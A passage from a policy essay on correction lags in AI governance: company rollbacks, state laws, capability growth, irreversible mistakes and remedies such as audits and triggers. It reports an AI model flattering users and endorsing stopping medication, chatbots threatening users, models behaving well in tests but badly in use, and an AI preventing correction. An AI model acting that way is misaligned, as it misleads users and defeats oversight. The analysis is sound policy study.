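The new state laws would probably not have helped Australia. California's 15-day limit covers critical safety incidents, which the law defines mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the reports go to California's emergency office. An incident in which a foreign government's portal was entered with minor effects would be hard to fit into that definition. But officials who hope to learn by trial and error most need to hear about minor incidents, because these reveal a weakness before anyone gets badly hurt. Leaving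 such disclosures largely to companies looks like a profitable error, though it would cost little to correct.

### Mistakes that companies undo themselves

AI companies have sometimes reversed their own decisions within days. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it praising absurd business plans and endorsing a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It had no specific test for flattery, and it later explained that it had released the update after it did well in user trials, even though some expert testers had felt something was slightly off.

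In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model had not yet harmed any outside customer, so shelving it is better evidence of restraint than withdrawing the flattering update.

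Both reversals cost OpenAI fairly little, however. It could return to the previous version of GPT-4o immediately, and it released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1. As with spray cans, a ready substitute made the decision easier. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 in the month when Australia learned of the Medicare breach, when another badly behaved model would have been especially embarrassing.

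A milder form of the same flattery lasted longer. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users missed its warmth, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. Families sued that year, alleging that the model had encouraged suicide or delusions. OpenAI had removed the earlier, embarrassing version within days, but it kept this popular one in ChatGPT until February 2026. Profit was not the only reason, since customers wanted the model.

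Publicity has had a similar effect at Meta. In August 2025 Reuters obtained internal guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and that it had removed those passages after the reporter asked about them. Its own staff had approved the guidelines, and the risk to children had not changed by the time Meta removed the passages, but the public was about to learn about them.

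### Profit or publicity

| Policy | Effect on firms | Clock starts | Change takes effect | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biden's executive order | Burden | Order signed, October 2023 | January 2025 | 15 months |
| Colorado's AI law | Burden | Law signed, May 2024 | First delay, August 2025 | 15 months |
| EU deadline for high-risk duties | Burden | Standards late, April 2025 | July 2026 | 15 months |
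| Companion chatbots for minors in California | Profit | First lawsuit over a child's death, October 2024 | January 2026 | 14 months |
| Nudification apps in the EU | Profit | Sensity's report, October 2020 | December 2026 | 6 years |

The first four times are nearly equal by coincidence. They don't all measure the same thing, because only the EU deadline can reasonably be called a burdening error with a known date of first evidence. The executive order and the Colorado law may have been sound, in which case governments removed or postponed them quickly without correcting a mistake.

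Taken at face value, the table is more consistent with the idea that reputational damage speeds up correction than with a simple rule that profitable mistakes last longer. California acted on companion chatbots about as fast as the EU gave its companies regulatory relief. Nudification apps went unregulated for years, even though they earned little for any important company, and legislators acted within months once Grok made the problem widely known.

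Publicity mattered much less when companies sought relief from a rule. Hardly any voters knew about the deadline for high-risk duties, and no scandal preceded its postponement. A letter from executives, requests from a few governments and a good argument about standards were enough. Companies can get relief through ordinary politics, while people harmed by a profitable mistake have usually needed a death, a scandal or a leaked document first. This asymmetry is real, but it comes from who has to attract attention, and a company's profits are only one of the factors that determine who does.

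Businesses also lost some important contests, including the Senate vote on preemption and the dispute over audits in Illinois. The three state laws require developers to publish their safety plans, and the Illinois law also requires them to hire auditors. None of the laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. OpenAI decided for itself to release the flattering version of GPT-4o and to hold back GPT-6.1, and under these laws it could legally make the next such decision alone.

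## What the delay means for relying on muddling through with AI

Leaving such decisions to companies and correcting their mistakes afterwards is sensible if AI does its damage slowly and the corrections come quickly. The histories of lead and cigarettes give reason to doubt that the corrections will be quick, and AI researchers disagree about how fast AI will do its damage.

### The case for learning from experience

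In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for patience. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect its largest effects to take decades, because somebody has to turn a new method into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations have to change how they work. They argue that governments therefore have time to see what goes wrong. They recommend what is in effect muddling through, though they don't use the term, with governments concentrating on reducing uncertainty and on resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

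Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), stresses that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, not when a company develops it, so hospitals, insurers, courts and regulators get a chance to intervene. Adoption can be slow even where access is easy. In one survey, the share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was about 11 per cent in 2023 and 12 per cent in 2024. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone can predict the harms well enough to prevent them in advance. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which has not happened, whereas the popularity of AI companions surprised most observers. A legislature that tried to prevent every harm in 2022 would probably have written rules for the wrong ones.

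Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) uses computer security as a precedent. When malicious programs began to spread through networks, defenders paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and patched it faster, rather than restricting access to the internet. In the rough early years, 15-year-olds brought down major websites. But tools that find flaws on a scale no unaided expert could match have been free for years, and defenders have used them well because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Kapoor and Narayanan would guard against biological attacks in a similar way, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, which helps whether or not the attacker has used AI. They think restricting AI models would gain a few months at most, because freely downloadable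 models are only that far behind the leading ones.

The argument doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but still think that human and organisational change will determine the pace of AI's effects. They see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended work. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results.

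The history of tobacco supports part of this case. Employers and cities banned indoor smoking without asking the tobacco companies, and a hospital can likewise patch its software without asking an AI company. Such measures cost AI companies little, so the companies have little reason to oppose them. But hardly anyone has much reason to campaign for them, because the benefits of better-defended schools and hospitals are spread across millions of people who would notice the difference only if something went wrong. Olson would not have expected those people to organise.

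Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies, and that accumulated veto points have left the American government bad at all three. They call its efforts so far "underwhelming". The government has taken no concrete action even on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, which people on both sides of the debate support. Lindblom made much the same complaint in 1979. The case for correcting mistakes gradually therefore depends on first repairing the policymaking process.

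Resilience also helps least where only the developer can find or fix the fault. If a model behaves well in tests but badly in use, a hospital can stop using it but can't find out what went wrong.

### When harm grows during the delay

If a mistake does harm at a steady rate h, the total over a correction lag L is hL, and tripling the lag triples the harm. But a product that is still spreading may do more harm each month. If the rate doubles every d months, the total is

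H = (h d / ln 2)(2^(L/d) − 1),

where ln 2 is about 0.693. With a doubling time of 12 months, a lag of 12 months produces as much harm as 17.3 months at the starting rate. A lag of 36 months produces as much as 121 months, which is seven times more.

The formula also works for harm that shrinks, with a negative d. The table gives totals in months of harm at the starting rate.

| Rate of harm | 12-month lag | 36-month lag | Effect of tripling the lag |
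| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halves every year | 8.7 | 15.1 | 1.75 times the harm |
| Steady | 12 | 36 | 3 times |
| Doubles every year | 17.3 | 121 | 7 times |

If people adapt enough to halve the harm every year, even an endless lag produces no more harm than 17.3 months at the initial rate. Kapoor and Narayanan in effect expect the first row, or at least not the third. Governments can be slow without doing much damage if hospitals, schools and ordinary users are learning to protect themselves in the meantime.

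When harm is growing, most of it comes at the end. In the bottom row, the last 12 months of the longer lag account for four-sevenths of the total. A repair that arrives one doubling time sooner always prevents more than half the harm. Hiding early evidence also adds to the damage. If a company conceals a problem for a year while the rate of harm doubles, a lag of the same length then does twice as much damage. The formula best suits the early years of a technology, because harm can't keep doubling as a product runs out of new people to affect.

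### How fast AI is changing

Nobody has measured the harm from AI well enough to know its doubling time, but researchers have measured capability. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks the length of task a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on a set of mostly software tasks. At that rate, it would double about 4.4 times during the EU's 16-month postponement, growing about 22-fold.

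The growth rate seems more reliable than the estimated task lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version, so there would still be four to five doublings in 16 months. But a systematic error in the human times could make the estimated lengths 2.3 times too long or too short.

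However, harm does not necessarily grow as fast as capability. A program that screens job applicants does not discriminate 22 times as much just because the model behind it can finish longer tasks. Real work is also messier than a test. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A 16-month lag would produce as much harm as 108 months at the starting rate if harm doubled every 3.6 months, 26 months if it doubled every year, and 16 months if it held steady.

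The more serious challenge to gradualism is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR studied this from inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its central estimate, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that within two to ten years AI will improve itself so much that arguments about what AI can't do will no longer matter.

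Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model can't remove obstacles outside itself, such as regulation or the habits of organisations, by improving its own design. In a footnote they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves such self-improvement. Elsewhere they concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. A criminal can use a new capability the day it appears, while the hospital he attacks may need a year to approve the budget for a defence.

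### Mistakes that no later step can undo

Correcting a policy doesn't always end the harm. Removing lead from gasoline didn't undo the damage the lead had already done to people, and some mistakes can't be stopped at all. Suppose a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and the model later proves able to help someone make a dangerous virus. Anyone may have copied the weights by then, and no government can recall the copies. In a more extreme case, an AI system or the people who control it might become powerful enough to prevent any correction, which would make the correction lag permanent.

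Lindblom's 1959 defence of small steps relied on later steps to repair earlier ones, so it gives no reason to muddle through when a mistake cannot be repaired. Experts disagree about how likely such mistakes are with AI. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepts that powerful AI without proper safeguards could cause "potentially irreversible harms". Narayanan and Kapoor think keeping AI under control does not seem particularly hard.

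A good record so far is weak evidence that muddling through with AI will keep working. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, point out that the space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before the launch that destroyed it. Even if each flight had a one-in-ten chance of disaster, nine safe flights in a row would happen 39 per cent of the time.

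Delay still matters for irreversible mistakes, because each month of waiting is another chance for one to occur. Suppose a dangerous practice begins with a 0.1 per cent chance each month of causing an irreversible disaster. If that monthly risk stays constant, the chance of disaster is 1.2 per cent over 12 months and 3.5 per cent over 36. If it rises gradually, doubling every year, the chances are about 1.7 and 11.4 per cent. A firm that profits from the practice can bring about this extra risk without intending to, by persuading regulators to study the problem for two more years before acting.

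Caution can also do lasting damage. Patients can die while a useful diagnostic program awaits approval, just as they can die from a faulty one, and Kapoor and Narayanan fear a permanent expansion of government power over what people may build and publish. But a company that waits six months to publish a model's weights can still publish them, and it can't take them back once it has. That is a reason to wait before taking steps that can't be undone, at least when waiting does little harm.

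### How much evidence to wait for

When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he wanted regulation to be based on empirical evidence. In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors similarly argued that governments should demand strong evidence before adopting "highly committal" AI policy. Casper and colleagues object that this demand can make the evidence harder to get. Developers hold much of it and publish what suits them. After Bing's chatbot threatened users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. A government that waits for evidence before requiring disclosure may therefore face a long delay.

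Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring a nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing information. They list 15 measures, including registering models, assessing risks and reporting incidents. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had nine of them fully in place and the United States had one, a government institute for AI safety.

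They also compare recent calls for more evidence on AI with a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress in 1965 against acting on tobacco too soon. The wording is strikingly similar, but that doesn't make the two arguments equally bad. In 1965 Congress already had the Surgeon General's report and 15 years of studies. Nobody can study cases of a catastrophe that AI has not yet caused, as Doll and Hill studied patients with lung cancer. The tobacco comparison is stronger for harms that companies may already have measured in private.

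Process rules also cost more than Casper and colleagues suggest when they call the risk of unneeded paperwork "practically negligible". The 1099 requirement was also only paperwork, but it would have applied to 40 million payers. Rules that cover a few developers with billions in funding cost much less. Companies also worry that the information will be used to justify stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this will happen only if the information persuades policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence.

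The dispute has narrowed since then. Bommasani also led the writing of the California report, which Newsom had requested. Bommasani and colleagues count modelling, simulations and historical cases as evidence, as well as observed harm, and recommend policies that generate more evidence. They conclude from the history of consumer products, including tobacco, that governments should "trust but verify", using the industry's expertise but having someone independent check its safety claims. Fist and Khan likewise find it unclear, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), how much automated research will speed up AI or endanger people, but still favour some preparation because the possible consequences are so serious.

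How soon to adopt substantive rules remains in dispute, and acting too early has real drawbacks. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software, wanted a way to read private messages, and investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann for releasing an encryption program in 1991. Kapoor and Narayanan note that encryption later became the foundation of online banking and shopping. The government did not lift most of the export controls until January 2000. This mistake burdened software companies and lasted for years despite their opposition, partly because intelligence agencies wanted to keep the controls.

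Asymmetric correction affects how much evidence a regulator should demand. Suppose a practice has a probability p of being harmful. Wrongly permitting it costs h a year for a lag of L₁ years, and wrongly restricting it costs c a year for a lag of L₂ years. Restricting it has the lower expected cost if

p h L₁ > (1 − p) c L₂.

If the yearly costs and the lags are equal, p must exceed 50 per cent. With the invented lags from the factory example, 20 years for the vapour and 2 for the filter, p need only exceed about 9 per cent. A regulator who expects mistaken permissions to last ten times as long as mistaken restrictions should therefore act on much weaker evidence.

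However, this calculation assumes that a sound restriction will last. If governments lift both sound and mistaken restrictions within two years, restricting a harmful practice may only postpone the harm. The regulator would then gain up to two years to collect evidence, and would have to use that time well.

### Acting early, in small steps

The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying difficulty in 1980. Governments could easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are clear, people have built factories, jobs and habits around it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), quote his conclusion that by then "control has become costly and slow". Leaded gasoline fits this description. Collingridge also named the problem of a few experts dominating a field of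 research after Kehoe, Ethyl's medical director.

Collingridge wanted governments to choose technologies whose mistakes people can find quickly and repair cheaply, rather than rely on better forecasts, which he did not think would solve the dilemma. This standard favours low fixed costs and many small units rather than a few large ones. He warned against projects such as nuclear power stations, which take years to build, cost a great deal and need specialised infrastructure.

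By these standards, some AI decisions are easy to correct and others are hard. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering version of GPT-4o within days because it still had the previous one. A data centre is harder to reverse because it costs billions and takes years to build, and its owners need customers for it whatever anyone later learns about the risks. Collingridge also described how planners build power stations to meet a generous forecast of demand, and consumers then use the extra electricity, which makes the forecast come true. Companies that build data centres for expected demand could make their own forecasts come true in a similar way.

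Genus and Stirling criticise Collingridge for not explaining how to identify the people a technology affects or give them real influence. Collingridge proposed cooperation between interest groups "sharing power, each having a veto". That would make it harder to commit to a bad technology, but a firm with a veto could also block its correction. Lindblom's 1979 article suggests that such vetoes could make small corrections too rare.

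Edward Woodhouse worked on the same problem from Lindblom's perspective. In *Averting Catastrophe* (1986), he and Joseph Morone asked how Americans had so far avoided disasters with several dangerous technologies. Ordinary trial and error was too risky because the first error might be a catastrophe, but nobody could work out the dangers in advance. They recommended an approach, which Woodhouse later called intelligent trial and error, in which regulators first protect against the worst plausible outcome. They then err on the side of caution, test the most serious risks deliberately instead of waiting for accidents, and relax or tighten the rules as they learn.

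Genetic engineering is their most encouraging case. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. Two years later the National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, required stricter laboratories for more dangerous work. Some of that work also had to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. To test a bad case, researchers then put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and exposed mice to them. They found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus itself. The institutes relaxed the rules in stages from 1979.

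Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run a city's water pumps. The city could start by letting the agent only advise the human operators at one small station. Engineers not paid by the company would feed it false sensor readings and try to trick it into emptying a reservoir. If the agent passed, it could run that station for a year with a manual override, then a second station. The city would also decide beforehand which failures would send the agent back to giving advice.

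Starting with a restriction also gives companies a reason to produce evidence. A company with a generous permission gains nothing by studying its harms, but if it must demonstrate safety before it can expand, it will pay for the tests, and competitors may check them. It may still publish only the favourable results, so regulators would have to require it to register every test in advance.

The method requires someone who can make the company wait, and Woodhouse knew how hard that could be. The 1993 edition of Lindblom's textbook *The Policy-Making Process*, which Woodhouse co-wrote, has a chapter on the position of business.

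### Remedies for each stage of the delay

Several measures could shorten the correction loop, though each acts mainly on one or two stages and gives companies somewhere to resist.

| Remedy | Stages it mainly shortens | How firms could block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident reporting | Noticing harm | Narrow definitions; keeping no records |
| Whistleblower protection | Noticing harm and tracing its cause | Confidentiality agreements |
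| Independent audits | Tracing the cause | Limiting access or publication |
| Liability | Tracing the cause and deciding | Immunity laws; arbitration; bankruptcy |
| Pre-agreed triggers | Reaching the agenda and deciding | Controlling the wording and measurement |
| Expiry dates | Reaching the agenda and deciding | Turning renewal into a routine |

The choice of remedy depends on the stage at which most of the delay occurs. Independent research in the 1920s might have prevented decades of leaded exhaust, but more research would have done less about cigarettes, since most of that delay came after the government's advisers had accepted the evidence.

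Bommasani and colleagues recommend a system for reporting harm from AI after its release, and note that existing agencies may be able to act on the reports without new powers. Companies can weaken such a system by lobbying for a definition of an incident too narrow to include cases like the Medicare breach, or by not recording dangers. Casper and colleagues cite legal advice that warns companies against keeping such records because they may turn up in court, and would therefore require developers to keep them. In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of near-accidents since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Similar leniency might bring in more reports from AI companies, but it would weaken liability if it also shielded them from lawsuits.

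Haugen's documents show how much one whistleblower can reveal, but companies can use contracts to discourage others from speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after the news site Vox reported it. California now protects some whistleblowers at large AI developers, but employees who report problems outside the legal definition still take a risk.

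An independent auditor can examine what outsiders can't, but the company may control what the auditor publishes. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that material had been redacted, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. This aim has both a legitimate safety rationale and a commercial one, and readers can't judge how much each contributed. Casper and colleagues suggest that companies publish a redacted version of their documents and give the government the full one. Companies could still try to choose a lenient auditor or persuade legislators to leave auditing voluntary.

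Liability gives a company its own reason to correct a profitable mistake if victims can sue successfully, because the mistake then costs it money. Courts can also order the company to hand over documents. Casper and colleagues propose letting courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its competitors, which none of the seven jurisdictions they reviewed allowed in early 2025. Companies can try to limit their liability by seeking immunity like that of Section 230, asking Congress to preempt state law, or requiring customers to settle disputes in private arbitration.

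Liability also works poorly for the largest harms. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI policy, accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to avoid catastrophic failures but finds serious limits to relying on them. One limit is that a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the damage. Compulsory insurance could close part of the gap if insurers could price the risk.

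A government or company can decide in advance what it will do if a measurement passes a threshold, so that nobody has to win the argument again under pressure. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when capabilities advance twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its assessment, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it.

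METR's range of 1.3 to 3 times includes the threshold of 2. A trigger that requires confidence that the company has crossed the threshold has therefore not been met, but one that requires only a good chance has. A useful trigger has to specify how much certainty it requires, who takes the measurement and what happens once it is met. A company that writes its own trigger can settle all of these in its own favour and revise the policy later.

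Veto points normally protect an existing permission. If the permission expires after three years, they work against the company instead, because it needs officials to renew it. But an expiry date on a safety rule helps companies, because they can end the rule by blocking its renewal. Legislators who want to counter asymmetric correction should therefore start by putting expiry dates on permissions and exemptions. The EU's exemption for high-risk AI systems already on the market would be a good candidate.

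Renewal can easily become a habit, though. Congress suspended the proposed saccharin ban for only 18 months at first, but it renewed the suspension repeatedly over the following decade. Saccharin turned out to be safe, so the renewals did no harm, but a legislature could renew a harmful permission just as routinely.
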